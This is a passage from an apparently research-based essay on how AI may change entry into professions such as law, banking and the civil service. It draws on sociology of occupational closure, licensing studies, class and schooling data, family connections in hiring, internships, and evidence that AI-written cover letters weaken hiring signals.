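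AI can help with a piece of work in some of the ways a colleague would. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it. The experiment doesn't show that people learn as much from AI as from a colleague, or that AI can recommend them for their next job. Someone who has learned from AI at home would also have to convince an employer, who may trust a familiar credential more.

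### Who learns well from AI

A subscription to a strong model costs far less than a private tutor or a year of unpaid work, so unequal access is probably the smaller problem, but it still exists. The University of Chicago Law School's *Rethinking Legal Education in the AI Era* (2026) says the school has negotiated licences with leading AI companies so that its students can use the tools practising lawyers use. Students at poorer institutions may have to rely on free tools.

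How much people learn with AI may depend largely on their habits. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose activity showed stronger signs of reliance on AI improved more slowly, except those who appeared on the rosters of elite programming competitions. These competitions ban AI, so they may simply select people who already use it well. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) found that access to AI widened the gap between students with more and less prior knowledge of programming. People who already know a subject can ask better questions and are more likely to notice a bad answer.

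These studies compare people by skill or knowledge, not by their parents' income or class. Young people from professional families often start out knowing more, so they may also learn more from AI, but that is an inference. AI could instead give the most help to people who have nobody else to ask. A student whose parents are lawyers can ask them what a partner expects from a memo, while another student might first learn it from a chatbot. An AI tutor could therefore produce more experts while either widening or narrowing the range of families they come from.

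### Borrowed expertise

*Borrowed expertise*, a July 2026 Brookings essay by a university professor, argues that today's productivity gains from AI depend on people who became experts before it existed. They know what to ask and when an answer is wrong because they spent years working through problems unaided. Beginners now skip that effort and firms hire fewer of them, so the essay calls the boom "partially a transfer from the future to the present" and argues that the gains may fade as today's experts retire.

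The support-agent study looks like a counterexample, since novices gained 34 per cent and the most experienced agents almost nothing. According to the essay, however, support work is mostly retrieving known answers, whereas real expertise means making decisions under uncertainty. The essay cites an experiment with management consultants, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026), in which consultants who used AI on a task beyond its abilities were 19 per cent less likely to reach the right answer.

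That experiment also counts against the essay, because the consultants had trained before generative AI was available and many still accepted its wrong answers. Lovett cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors in Poland who looked for growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found growths in 22 per cent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28 per cent before. The study wasn't randomised, but it suggests that expertise built before AI can fade.

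The essay takes seriously the idea of an AI tutor for everyone, citing the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom's finding that one-to-one tutoring beat group teaching by about two standard deviations. Later trials have found much smaller effects, averaging nearer 0.4 standard deviations. The essay's main objection is that students ask AI for answers rather than hints, and that no company sells a model designed to make them struggle. The claim about companies is no longer quite right, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added study modes in 2025 that guide users with questions. But students can switch these modes off, so the objection that they choose answers over hints still stands.

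The essay also overstates how much firms depend on juniors they trained themselves. It says a firm cannot acquire its senior expertise from outside, yet large American law firms recruit many of their associates from rivals. Its warning about a whole industry cutting back at once, which Lovett also gives, is more convincing.

Nobody has spent a whole career working with AI, so the forecast about the 2040s is still untested. The patent trial gives it some support, since only people with years of experience clearly improved their own judgement by using AI. The cancer experiments are some evidence against it, because complete beginners learned from AI and kept what they had learned for at least a few more scans. Professional exams taken without AI could test the forecast sooner, if researchers compared people with the same amount of experience who trained before and after AI arrived. The researchers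 would have to account for changes in who gets a training place, because a profession that admits fewer, better-prepared people could keep its pass rate up even if training got worse.

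## How open were these professions before AI?

Law, banking and the senior civil service recruited from a narrow part of society long before AI could do entry-level work. If AI closes an entry route, it harms people from poorer homes only if they were using that route, so to judge the effect we need to know how many of them were.

### Why occupations keep people out

The idea of social closure comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922, he argued that when many people compete for the same living, some of them use a characteristic their rivals lack, such as a religion, a family line or a diploma, to shut those rivals out. The characteristic does not have to be related to the work.

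In *Marxism and Class Theory* (1979), the British sociologist Frank Parkin separated rules that exclude people because of the group they were born into from rules that exclude them for failing an individual test. Modern professions mostly rely on tests and qualifications, which look fairer, but Parkin thought they often had a similar result, because educated parents can prepare their children for exams. A qualification also protects weak members of a profession, since nobody examines them again. He noted that sport and entertainment, where everybody can see how good someone is, rarely restrict entry by qualification.

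British data support him in part. *Elitist Britain 2025*, a report for the Sutton Trust, a social mobility charity (Holt-White, Latham and colleagues, 2025), traced the schooling of people in leading positions. About 7 per cent of the British population went to a private school, compared with 5 per cent of top male footballers and 62 per cent of senior judges. But the figure for England's male cricketers was 59 per cent, probably because private schools have the pitches and the coaches. A career in which ability is easy to see can still be closed to children who don't get the chance to develop that ability.

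In *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), Magali Sarfatti Larson examined how professions acquired their power. She described doctors, lawyers and engineers in nineteenth-century Britain and America as working to create a market for their services and control it. Customers couldn't easily judge these services, so the professions standardised training, moved much of it into universities, and asked the state to restrict or ban unqualified competitors.

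In *The System of Professions* (1988), Andrew Abbott argued that professions should be studied together because they compete for tasks, and one profession's gain is usually another's loss. Abstract knowledge helps a profession claim new problems, while outsiders can easily take over work that has become routine. For example, English solicitors had a legal monopoly on handling house sales for a fee until 1985, when Parliament opened this fairly routine work to a new occupation, licensed conveyancers.

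If AI took over document review and first drafts, Weber and Parkin would expect lawyers, with less work to share, to raise the entry requirements even if the remaining work were no harder. The new requirements would probably suit their own children. Larson's account suggests that lawyers would redefine law as a matter of judgement, press for a rule that a qualified lawyer must sign whatever the AI produces, and leave universities to provide the training that firms had dropped, at the student's expense. Abbott would expect a fight over the routine work. Accountants, paralegals or software companies might win it, which would leave lawyers with a smaller area of work to defend.

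Autor and Thompson's framework makes the simpler prediction that entry gets harder or easier depending on the skill the remaining tasks require. The sociologists argue that entry requirements can change even when the tasks don't. The two views are hard to tell apart in practice, because professions that raise their requirements say the work has become more demanding.

### What licences do to pay

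If closure works, it should raise pay. LSE's *College majors can help unlock certain jobs* (2024) explains that people already in an occupation can charge more when it admits fewer newcomers. The American sociologist Kim Weeden tested this in *Why Do Some Occupations Pay More than Others?* (2002). She recorded which American occupations used each of five forms of closure: licences, educational credentials, voluntary certificates, professional associations and unions. She found that closure was associated with higher earnings, after allowing for differences in workers' education and experience. In *Occupational Closure and Wage Inequality in Germany and the United Kingdom* (2013), she and Thijs Bol found the same in two countries with very different labour markets.

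Licences now cover far more people than those in the old professions. American states first used them mainly for skilled professionals such as doctors and dentists, then extended them to electricians, estate agents and hairdressers. By 2022, 21.7 per cent of employed Americans worked under a licence, about twice the share in unions, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes such rules. Norris and Timmons found that between 1983 and 2019 the pay gap between licensed workers and similar unlicensed ones rose significantly in high-paying occupations but not in lower-paying ones. Highly skilled work also has the strictest licences, so they think the rise fits a growing demand for skill and isn't clear evidence of monopoly.

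All such comparisons are uncertain because licensed workers may be better at their jobs in ways the data don't show. The sociologist Beth Redbird instead studied what happened as states introduced new licences, and found that licensing had no effect on wages and widened access to the occupation (*Occupational licensing has no effect on wages*, Work in Progress, 2017). She thinks access widened because a published list of requirements replaces informal barriers, such as needing to know someone. She also thinks licensing widens the pay gap between men and women, because more women enter licensed occupations but find it harder to move up within them. In Norway, licences and strong unions were associated with much smaller pay gaps between immigrants and other workers in the same occupation, according to *The Sheltering Effect of Occupational Closure?*.

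So a formal barrier can help outsiders if the alternative is an informal one. That matters for the fear that AI will close the professions, because employers are freest to choose people who remind them of themselves in the jobs with the fewest written rules, such as those in investment banking and consulting.

### Britain

The best British data on access come from the Labour Force Survey, a large government survey that since 2014 has asked people what job their main earning parent had when they were 14. The sociologists Laurison and Friedman (2016) used it in *The class pay gap in Britain's higher professional and managerial occupations* to compare top occupations. They found that the children of senior managers and professionals dominated law, medicine and finance, while engineering and IT recruited more widely. In *The Class Ceiling* (2019), they calculated that doctors' children were 24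 times as likely as other people to become doctors, and lawyers' children 17 times as likely to become lawyers.

People from working-class homes who entered these occupations still earned about 17 per cent less than colleagues from privileged homes, a difference of up to £7,350 a year. They more often worked in smaller firms and outside London, which explained some of the gap, but a substantial part remained after Laurison and Friedman controlled for education, experience and other influences on pay. When the two interviewed staff at an accountancy firm, an architecture practice and a broadcaster for the book, they found that careers often depended on a senior colleague taking an interest in someone, and that seniors tended to choose juniors like themselves. If that is typical, beginners in the same office were already getting different amounts of training before AI.

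Parental occupation covers almost everyone, including people educated abroad, and is the measure the Sutton Trust recommends to employers. But its professional category is broad enough to include both the daughter of a provincial accountant and the son of a hedge-fund manager, and the measure depends on people's memory and willingness to answer. The SRA, which asks law firms to survey their staff, found in 2021 that about 58 per cent of lawyers came from professional households, compared with 37 per cent of workers nationally. About 17 per cent came from working-class households, compared with 39 per cent nationally.

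Researchers usually have to rely on schooling to judge the social background of people at the very top, because biographies mention it and often leave out parents' jobs. The table gives Holt-White and colleagues' figures for seven groups, with the number of people they could trace.

| Group | Private school | Grammar school | Comprehensive | School abroad | Traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | 62% | 15% | 21% | 1% | 149 of 158 |
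| Diplomats | 53% | 17% | 28% | 2% | 105 of 154 |
| Permanent secretaries | 47% | 18% | 29% | 6% | 34 of 44 |
| Heads of public bodies | 28% | 17% | 45% | 10% | 98 of 170 |
| Technology company chiefs | 26% | 9% | 23% | 42% | 65 of 105 |
| Members of Parliament | 24% | 12% | 62% | 2% | 553 of 650 |
| FTSE 100 chief executives | 18% | 14% | 16% | 53% | 74 of 100 |

(Permanent secretaries are the most senior civil servants, comprehensives are state schools that don't select by ability, and the FTSE 100 are the largest companies on the London stock market.)

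Across all the groups in the study, 36 per cent went to private school, down from 39 per cent in 2019, partly because the researchers changed which groups they included. Less than 1 per cent of the population went to Oxford or Cambridge, but 75 per cent of senior judges and 66 per cent of permanent secretaries did.

Business looks more open in the figures than it is. More than half of FTSE 100 chief executives went to school abroad, and Holt-White and colleagues have no information on whether those schools were expensive. Among those who went to school in Britain, 37 per cent went to private schools, as did about 45 per cent of technology company chiefs schooled in Britain.

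The researchers did not trace everyone, which makes some shares uncertain. Of the 65 technology chiefs they traced, 17 went to private school. If none of the other 40 did, the true share is 16 per cent, and if all of them did, it is 54 per cent. For judges, the same calculation gives a range of only 58 to 64 per cent. In small groups, a few people can also change the percentage sharply. The share of permanent secretaries from private schools fell from 59 to 47 per cent between 2019 and 2025. That is weak evidence of reform, because the fall amounts to about four people in a group of 34, and half of it matched a rise in those who went to school abroad.

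Private schooling is a fair proxy for family money. Three-quarters of British private-school pupils in their last year of compulsory schooling come from the richest quarter of households, and 13 per cent come from the poorer half. It misses privilege within the state system, though, because grammar schools and the best comprehensives also take mostly better-off children. It also reflects past access. A judge of 62 started secondary school in the 1970s, so the schooling of today's judges reflects how open the route into law was then, as well as what happened during their careers. The share of senior judges from comprehensives has risen from 4 to 21 per cent since 2014, partly because people who were at school after most grammar schools closed have now reached the bench.

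The civil service has better data than most employers, and the data show that the share of staff from privileged backgrounds rises with grade. About 70 per cent of senior civil servants come from privileged backgrounds, compared with 45 per cent of those in the lowest grades, according to Institute for Government research cited by Holt-White and colleagues. Only 18 per cent of senior civil servants come from disadvantaged backgrounds. The Social Mobility Commission, a public body that advises the British government, found that this was close to the 1967 figure. It blamed an unwritten code of accent, manner and attitude that people had to master to be promoted.

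Entry has widened somewhat. The share of recruits to the graduate Fast Stream who had been eligible for free school meals as children, a sign of low family income, rose from 7.4 per cent in 2016 to 15.5 per cent in 2024. Applicants from private schools were still more than twice as likely to succeed as those from state schools. Free school meals identify only poor families, so this measure leaves out the large group of children whose parents were neither poor nor professional.

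### The United States

American researchers can use tax records where British researchers use biographies, and the tax records are much better evidence. *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2023) links parents' and children's tax returns to test scores and to the admissions records of several selective colleges. (This is John Friedman, an economist, not the sociologist who studied class pay.) It concentrates on 12 private "Ivy-Plus" colleges: the eight Ivy League universities, Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford. Less than half of one per cent of Americans attend these colleges, but their former students include more than a tenth of the chief executives of the 500 largest companies, a quarter of senators, and three-quarters of the Supreme Court justices appointed in the past half-century.

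Those figures cover where leaders studied but not whether they grew up rich or poor. Family money does affect who attends these colleges. Children of the richest 1 per cent, with parental incomes above $611,000, were more than twice as likely to attend an Ivy-Plus college as middle-class children with the same test scores. Two-thirds of this gap arose because the colleges admitted the richer children more often, and the rest came from differences in who applied and who accepted a place.

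Three practices explained the admissions advantage. Preference for the children of former students accounted for 46 per cent of it, recruitment of athletes for 24 per cent, and higher ratings for activities and character for about 31 per cent. Pupils from private high schools got much better ratings for activities and character than public school pupils with the same test scores. After allowing for the benefit of the college itself, Chetty and colleagues found that test scores and academic ratings predicted success after college, but none of the three practices did. At the leading public universities, rich and poor applicants with the same scores had almost the same chance of admission.

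To test whether such colleges merely admit people who would have succeeded anyway, Chetty and colleagues looked at applicants on waiting lists. Some got in for reasons unrelated to their prospects, for instance because the college orchestra needed their instrument. As a check, the researchers showed that other colleges' admission decisions on the same people didn't predict who came off the list. Attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of a leading public university hardly changed average earnings. But it raised the chance of reaching the top 1 per cent of earners by 60 per cent (50 per cent in a later version of the paper) and roughly tripled the chance of working at a prestigious firm.

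These colleges therefore pass on privilege and also add to it. The study's main results on admissions cover students who entered between 2010 and 2015, well before employers had AI. The study leaves out nearly all international students because their parents don't file American tax returns, and income in a few years is an imperfect measure of family wealth.

In America's top occupations, too, people from working-class homes earned almost $20,000 a year less than colleagues from privileged ones. The gap was about $11,700 after Laurison and Friedman (2024) controlled for education, race and other factors in *The Class Ceiling in the United States*. It was largest among white people, so it isn't simply a racial pay gap.

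### A system without elite colleges

Germany is a useful check on whether a few famous schools and universities are to blame for closed professions in Britain and America. It has few private schools of the British kind, its public universities charge little or nothing, and employers have traditionally cared less about which one a person attended. A large share of young people train through apprenticeships that lead to nationally recognised qualifications. But most German states sort children into academic and vocational schools at about the age of ten, and parents' education strongly influences where they are placed.

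The sociologist Michael Hartmann followed several thousand Germans who earned doctorates in law, economics or engineering between the 1950s and the 1980s. Although they all had the highest qualification available, those from upper-class families were much more likely to reach the top of large companies than those from working-class or lower-middle-class families. Hartmann attributed this to boards choosing people whose manner and confidence matched their own. He measured class by the father's occupation, and his youngest subjects are now near retirement. Still, the finding suggests that abolishing Oxbridge or the Ivy League would not by itself open up the top jobs.

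### How people without degrees used to get in

Until the 1970s a school leaver in England could become a solicitor without going to university. The usual route was five years as an articled clerk, working in a solicitor's office under a training contract while studying for the Law Society's exams. Money still limited who could take this route. Many clerks in the early twentieth century paid the solicitor a premium and earned little or no salary, so their families had to support them. In 1971 an official committee under the judge Roger Ormrod recommended that law become a graduate profession, and the school-leaver route dwindled. Solicitor apprenticeships, which pay a wage, reopened a version of it in the 2010s.

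Americans could once become lawyers by "reading law" in an attorney's office. Robert Jackson, who sat on the Supreme Court from 1941 to 1954, trained mainly that way. Under pressure from the American Bar Association, most states began to require law school, and only a handful, including California, still let people qualify through office study. This history fits Larson's account well, because the profession moved training from the workplace to universities, and candidates then needed the money for a degree before anyone would consider them.

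British banks hired boys of 16 or 18 as clerks, who studied for the Institute of Bankers' exams in the evenings and could hope to manage a branch. A few rose much higher, including Brian Pitman, who joined Lloyds Bank from grammar school in 1952 and ran it from 1983 to 1997. Women did much of the same work, but for decades the banks expected them to resign when they married. From the 1960s computers took over the ledgers that clerks had kept by hand, and by the 1990s credit-scoring software was taking over many of the lending decisions that branch managers had made. Meanwhile the banks began hiring graduates separately for senior careers. The clerk's job remained for a time, but it no longer offered much chance of promotion.

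AI can't have closed any of these routes. Automation contributed in banking, while rules and fashion were the main causes in law. Only about one young Briton in twenty went to university in 1960, so employers who wanted clever people from ordinary homes had to hire them at 16 or 18. By the 2000s many such people were going to university and applying as graduates. The end of the articled clerk therefore reduced access less than it might seem, although students now pay for the years when a clerk might have been earning.

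Promotion from the ranks has lasted longest in the police. British police chiefs have nearly always started as constables. The army recruits most of its future generals directly as officers, and soldiers commissioned from the ranks usually become officers too late to go far. Holt-White and colleagues found that 63 per cent of senior military officers had gone to private school, against 21 per cent of police chiefs and elected police commissioners, though they could trace only about half of each group. The army has attracted richer families for centuries, so the police's single entry point doesn't explain the whole difference, but it probably explains some of it. In 2020 the police in England and Wales began to require new officers to have a degree or earn one while training, though ministers later restored a route without one.

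American employers have added degree requirements without any change in the law. Joseph Fuller and Manjari Raman of Harvard Business School reported in *Dismissed by Degrees* (2017) that 67 per cent of adverts for production supervisors in 2015 required a college degree, when only 16 per cent of people doing the job had one. Supervising a production line was a common way for factory workers to move up. Unless employers wanted a new kind of supervisor, they were requiring far more education than the job needed, as Weber would have expected.

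### Robots and the next job up

Machines can also block careers without taking anyone's job. In *Robotization and occupational mobility*, an article for Brookings, the economists Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026) studied how American workers' prospects changed between 2000 and 2016. They used more than 18 million résumés to measure how often people moved from each occupation to every other, and combined this with local wages to estimate "career value", the lifetime earnings a person can expect from where they are now. A construction foreman may have a higher career value than someone who earns slightly more, because foremen often become project managers.

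Rising wages added about $16,100 to the average career value over the period, in 2000 dollars, but shrinking chances of moving to a better-paid occupation took away $12,500. In 2004, production workers often moved into management, engineering and other better-paid fields. By 2016 they did so much less often, and moves to similar or worse jobs had become more common.

To estimate how much robots contributed, Petrova and colleagues compared areas whose industries used more or fewer of them. American firms might buy robots because of local conditions that also affect careers, so the researchers used robot adoption in the same industries in Europe to predict adoption in America. One extra robot per 1,000 workers lowered career value in an area by about 1.5 per cent, or $3,360. About two-thirds of that came from lower wages and one-third from fewer moves up. Workers with degrees lost about as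 much as those without.

In the robot study, people with 6 to 20 years' experience lost the most, and those in their first five years were partly shielded, perhaps because they could still change direction. In the payroll data on AI, by contrast, the youngest workers lost ground first. The robot study also has limits. Résumés from job sites probably underrepresent people who rarely look for work online, and an area's mix of industries is only a rough guide to where the robots are. Petrova and colleagues say it may be too early to tell whether AI will have similar effects.

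Their article also mentions nineteenth-century shoemakers who lost their craft to machines. These men earned less for the rest of their lives, and their sons did worse too, because they could no longer follow their fathers into the trade. Passing the trade from father to son was a kind of closure, and mechanisation ended it without making anyone in those families better off.

### Does it matter who gets the top jobs?

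Alun Francis, who chairs the Social Mobility Commission, thinks the subject gets too much attention. He argues that moving more people from poorer homes into the professions through prestigious universities concerns few people and is a "zero sum game", because each newcomer displaces someone else. He would rather increase the number of good jobs and remove obstacles for new businesses.

American estimates support his point about scale. Chetty and colleagues estimate that ending the three admissions advantages of the rich would bring about 145 more students a year from the bottom 95 per cent of families to a typical Ivy-Plus college. Across the 12 colleges, that is about 1,740 students a year, in a country where around four million people turn 18 annually. The economists say such changes can't increase mobility much by themselves, because the gaps between rich and poor children open long before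 anyone applies to college. They defend the reform instead on the grounds that leaders make decisions for everyone else and that their backgrounds influence those decisions.

Francis was introducing an essay by the economists Aghion, Blundell and Jaravel (2024) whose evidence partly undercuts the claim that the game is zero-sum. They describe research linking American patents to inventors' childhoods, which found that children who were outstanding at maths at about the age of eight were far more likely to become inventors if their parents were in the top fifth of incomes. The economists call the children who could have become inventors but didn't "lost Einsteins". If an able child from a poor family would have invented something that the person in their place did not, keeping them out harms society as well as the child.

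The same essay supports Francis on remedies. Across American localities, children from the poorest fifth of families were more likely to reach the top fifth where new firms patented more, while patenting by established firms showed no such link. This is a correlation, and places where new firms patent more may also have better schools. The finding also concerns invention, where a newcomer can start a company without anyone's permission. Aspiring judges and permanent secretaries can't create their own posts, so they must compete for a fixed number.

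## Who gets the places when there are fewer of them?

If employers cut places but choose people exactly as before, the mix of backgrounds may narrow only a little. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a profession, half of them from working-class homes, and employers take the highest scorers on a test. Suppose both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, but the working-class average is half a standard deviation lower. With 1,000 places, about 29 per cent go to working-class applicants. With 600 places, the pass mark rises and their share falls to about 27 per cent. For the mix to change much more than that, employers would have to choose differently when places are short, by relying more on connections, famous universities or people who can afford to wait.

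### Parents' workplaces

The best evidence on how scarcity affects the role of connections in finding work comes from Sweden, where youth unemployment rose from under 5 per cent in the late 1980s to over 20 per cent a few years later. In *When Strong Ties are Strong*, Kramarz and Skans (2013) followed nearly 600,000 people who finished their education between 1988 and 1995, each for seven years. They defined a person's first stable job as the first that lasted at least four months of a year and paid at least three months of a full-time janitor's wages. One in ten found that job at a workplace where a parent worked.

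Graduates could end up at a parent's workplace without any favouritism, because a mechanic's son may train as a mechanic in a town with one big garage. So Kramarz and Skans compared graduates who left the same school in the same year with the same kind of qualification. For each workplace, they compared the share of graduates with a parent there who started work there with the share of their classmates without a parent there who did. About half of one per cent of the classmates started there, and having a parent there added about six percentage points. Children rarely joined a workplace their parent had already left, or another site of the parent's firm. The parent's presence therefore seems to matter more than skills that run in the family.

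| Education | First stable job at a parent's workplace | Advantage over classmates, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory school only | 14% | 9.0 |
| High school, vocational | 11.5% (both high-school groups) | 6.6 |
| High school, academic | 11.5% (both high-school groups) | 7.4 |
| University | 3.2% | 1.8 |

Kramarz and Skans found that parents mattered more where unemployment was higher, as the argument about scarcity predicts. But they found no such increase for university graduates, the group from which law firms, banks and ministries mostly recruit. Among people with the same level of education, those with low grades benefited most. Kramarz and Skans think employers know little about a school leaver with few qualifications, and judge them partly by a parent who has worked there for years. Employers already know something about a graduate from the degree.

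The study can't rule out that connections matter in the professions, because it looks in detail only at relatives' own workplaces. A lawyer's daughter who gets a traineeship at a firm run by her mother's friend counts as having no family tie. Sweden may also be a poor guide to other countries. Nybom, Rodríguez Mora and Salvanes (2026), in *Social Mobility in Western Countries*, place the Nordic countries among the rich countries where children's incomes depend least on their parents', and the United States and Britain among those where they depend most.

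Using American records, Staiger (2025), in *The Intergenerational Transmission of Employers and the Earnings of Young Workers*, found that 29 per cent of Americans work for a parent's employer at least once by the age of 30. Five per cent have their first stable job there, and this share ranges from 2 per cent for children of the lowest-earning 1 per cent of parents to 7 per cent for children of the highest-earning 1 per cent. Young people were five times as likely to join the firm where a parent worked as one that the parent would join soon afterwards.

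Staiger estimated the effect on pay by comparing children whose parents worked at the same firm but who started work in different years, when the firm happened to be hiring more or fewer people. Those who took a job at a parent's employer earned 24 per cent more at first than they would have elsewhere. The gain was more than twice as large for children of the top 40 per cent of earners as for children of the bottom 40 per cent. Without these jobs, young people's first earnings would depend about 12 per cent less on their parents' earnings.

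Most of that gain came from better-paid manual jobs, which young people took instead of unskilled service work. Within families, children without a college degree were twice as likely to work for a parent's employer as their graduate siblings. Parents mostly used these connections to help a less academic child, and rarely to get a graduate into a profession. Staiger's method also relies on firms hiring fewer of their employees' children when they hire fewer people overall. High unemployment across a region may make a parent's help more valuable, but a hiring freeze at the parent's own firm removes much of that help.

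The top of the income scale may be different. Corak and Piraino (2011) found in *The Intergenerational Transmission of Employers* that about 40 per cent of young Canadian men had at some time worked for an employer of their father's, and that between 6 and 9 per cent had the same main employer as their father in adulthood. Sharing an employer was most common among sons of the very highest earners. It was also more common when the father had income from self-employment, so some of these sons were probably joining a family business.

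### Degrees and universities

When many people want each job, an employer can ask for more qualifications and still fill it. *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018), by the economists Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn, compares online job adverts in American cities that the 2007–09 recession hit harder or less hard. Employers in the harder-hit cities raised their education and experience requirements more, and had not lowered them again by the end of 2015. If they had raised them only because they had many applicants to choose from, the requirements should have fallen as the number of applicants fell. Hershbein and Kahn argue that the recession pushed firms to adopt new technology. Their evidence is that requirements rose most where firms also invested more in equipment.

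But some employers probably were taking advantage of a weak job market. Alicia Sasser Modestino, Daniel Shoag and Joshua Ballance found that employers eased their requirements as the American job market improved between 2010 and 2014. For each percentage-point fall in local unemployment, the share of job adverts asking for a degree fell by about 0.27 percentage points. The professions already required a degree, so more competition for places would more likely affect which universities employers accept.

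For *Ivies, Extracurriculars, and Exclusion* (2011), the sociologist Lauren Rivera studied how elite firms make that choice. She interviewed 120 people who hired for leading American investment banks, law firms and consultancies, and spent nine months inside one firm's recruiting department. Econlib (2011), an economics blog, quotes long extracts from the paper. The people hiring were busy professionals who read CVs on trains and in taxis, spending between ten seconds and four minutes on each. They strongly preferred candidates from four universities because they trusted the admissions offices to have picked clever people. They didn't think these universities taught anything especially useful, and some called the teaching too abstract. About a third ignored a university's prestige, and those who had attended a top university were more likely to consider it.

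The firms then screened applicants with famous degrees for impressive hobbies, such as sport at national level. Rivera said that parental income is the strongest predictor of who takes part in organised activities of this kind, according to NYU Law's *Lauren Rivera questions meritocratic assumptions in Big Law hiring*. Chetty and colleagues found that in college admissions, ratings for such activities favour the rich without predicting later success.

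Rivera did her interviews between 2006 and 2008, mostly before the financial crisis cut hiring, so these firms were choosing this way when places were fairly plentiful. Many more applicants would give them another reason to do so. Reading 3,000 applications for four minutes each takes 200 hours, whereas spending ten seconds on each to check the university takes about eight.

### Money while waiting

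The Sutton Trust reported in 2025 that 55 per cent of recent British graduates from middle-class homes had done an internship, against 36 per cent of those from working-class homes, and that the gap had grown since 2018. Most of these internships were unpaid or paid less than the minimum wage. Employers value the experience. When John Nunley and colleagues sent American firms made-up CVs, those listing an internship received about 14 per cent more interview requests.

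Unpaid work can also leave graduates worse off. Angus Holford, an economist at the University of Essex, found that British graduates who were interns six months after university earned about £3,500 a year less three years later than those who had gone straight into a paid job. The interns may have had weaker prospects to begin with. The gap was smaller for those with professional parents or a private education, perhaps because they could use the internship to meet people their parents would have known how to approach.

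Big law firms and banks pay their interns well, so this filter matters more in fields such as politics, the media and the arts. In English law, the cost comes instead from the exams for new solicitors, which are about £5,000, not including teaching. Large firms pay these fees for their trainees, but people trying to qualify without such a firm usually pay their own.

A small amount of cash can decide whether someone takes a job. Lucas Coffman and colleagues tested this in *Liquidity Affects Job Choice* (2019), an experiment with Teach For America, which places graduates as teachers in poor areas. Nearly 7,300 successful applicants had asked for help with moving and living costs until their first pay cheque, and the researchers randomly offered some of them more. An extra $600 made no difference to most applicants, but among those with the greatest need it raised the share who joined by about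 12 percentage points. A loan worked as well as a grant, so these applicants lacked cash in hand but expected to be able to repay a loan. If hiring slows and graduates wait longer for a first salary, more of them will probably run out of money and take the first job they can get.

### When every applicant writes a good letter

Someone with no contacts and a degree from an unfamiliar university could once try to stand out with a careful application. Economists call such an application a signal, because writing one takes effort and able people who suit the job find it easier. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how much this signal was worth on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short programming jobs. They used a language model to score how closely each application fitted the job.

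Before AI writing tools spread, a letter tailored one standard deviation better was associated with the same increase in an applicant's chance of getting the job as a bid $26 lower, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Better-tailored letters also predicted who would finish the job successfully. After the tools spread, employers paid far less attention to tailoring, and it no longer predicted success. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of the earlier market without useful letters, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often.

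This result doesn't transfer directly to graduate jobs. In the simulation, employers who can't tell applicants apart choose those who ask for less pay, and abler people tend to ask for more. A law firm pays all its trainees about the same, so it would have to use some other signal to choose between them. If that signal led it to pick less able trainees, the firm would be worse off, but rich families would benefit only if the signal favoured them.

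In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave some of its workers a tool that wrote cover letters for them. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million applications from before and after. The link between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52 per cent, while the link between a worker's reputation score and a reply strengthened by 22 per cent. The number of people hired didn't change, but the shift towards reputation may favour established workers over newcomers, who have no score yet.

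Even before AI, letters favoured applicants whose educated parents could check them. AI gives everyone the same help. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that in two field experiments, AI improved the letters of weaker applicants most. But they did not get more interviews, because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that recruiters care little about. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* reports that employers and investors were 4 to 9 per cent less accurate in judging people who could use ChatGPT, though in some settings their accuracy improved.

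AI-written cover letters can't have done much damage at elite firms, because only about 15 per cent of Rivera's evaluators reported looking at cover letters. The employers with most to lose are those that used letters to find unusual people. One is Bronte, an Australian investment firm, whose co-founder John Hempton describes its experience in *AI and hiring* (2026). Bronte used to give at least a five-minute interview to anyone who had a reasonable claim to a job and had written to it personally, which meant 40 to 60 interviews a year. AI has brought five times as many applicants, so Hempton now has to reject most of them without meeting them, and he thinks he does it badly.

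### Have employers gone back to connections and favoured universities?

Some employers have gone back to recruiting from favoured universities. The research firm Veris Insights surveyed more than 150 companies in 2025 and found that 26 per cent recruited only from a short list of universities, up from 17 per cent in 2022 (Angelo, 2026, *‘Employers are increasingly turning to degree and GPA’ in hiring*). McKinsey, which once told applicants that it hired people, not degrees, now holds recruiting events at 20 universities. Recruiters said that AI had made CVs look alike, but also that visiting many campuses is expensive and that their companies care less about diversity than they did.

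The survey is so small that chance could account for much of the nine-point rise. The new figure also looks like a return to how companies recruited in 2018 and 2019, before a few years of wider recruiting. AI may have sped up the return, but firms had other reasons for it.

The software company Ashby analysed 38 million job applications made between 2021 and 2024. Westmark, in *Are referred candidates more likely to get hired?*, reports that 40 per cent of referred candidates, meaning those recommended by an employee, got an interview. For people who applied without a referral or an approach from the company, the chance of an offer fell from 7 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Growth in applications could explain nearly all of this fall, even if employers' preference for insiders hadn't changed. Direct applications roughly tripled over the period, and three times as many applications for the same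 number of offers would cut the chance from 7 in 1,000 to a little over 2. Direct applicants remained the largest source of hires.

Gem's *Key takeaways from the 2026 Recruiting Benchmarks Report*, which covers 165 million applications up to May 2025, reports similar results. Referred candidates were 11 times as likely to get the job as people who simply applied, but job boards and companies' own advertising supplied about half of all hires. Gem and Ashby sell recruiting software and their figures cover their own customers, so the results may not hold for law firms or ministries.

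A referral could lead to a job because the candidate is better or because the firm holds them to a lower standard. The software company Shopify found no difference in performance between referred staff and those who had applied directly, according to Ashby's *Talent Trends*. If Shopify had held referred candidates to a lower standard, they would probably have performed worse. But the result also gives a firm no reason to prefer people its staff know.

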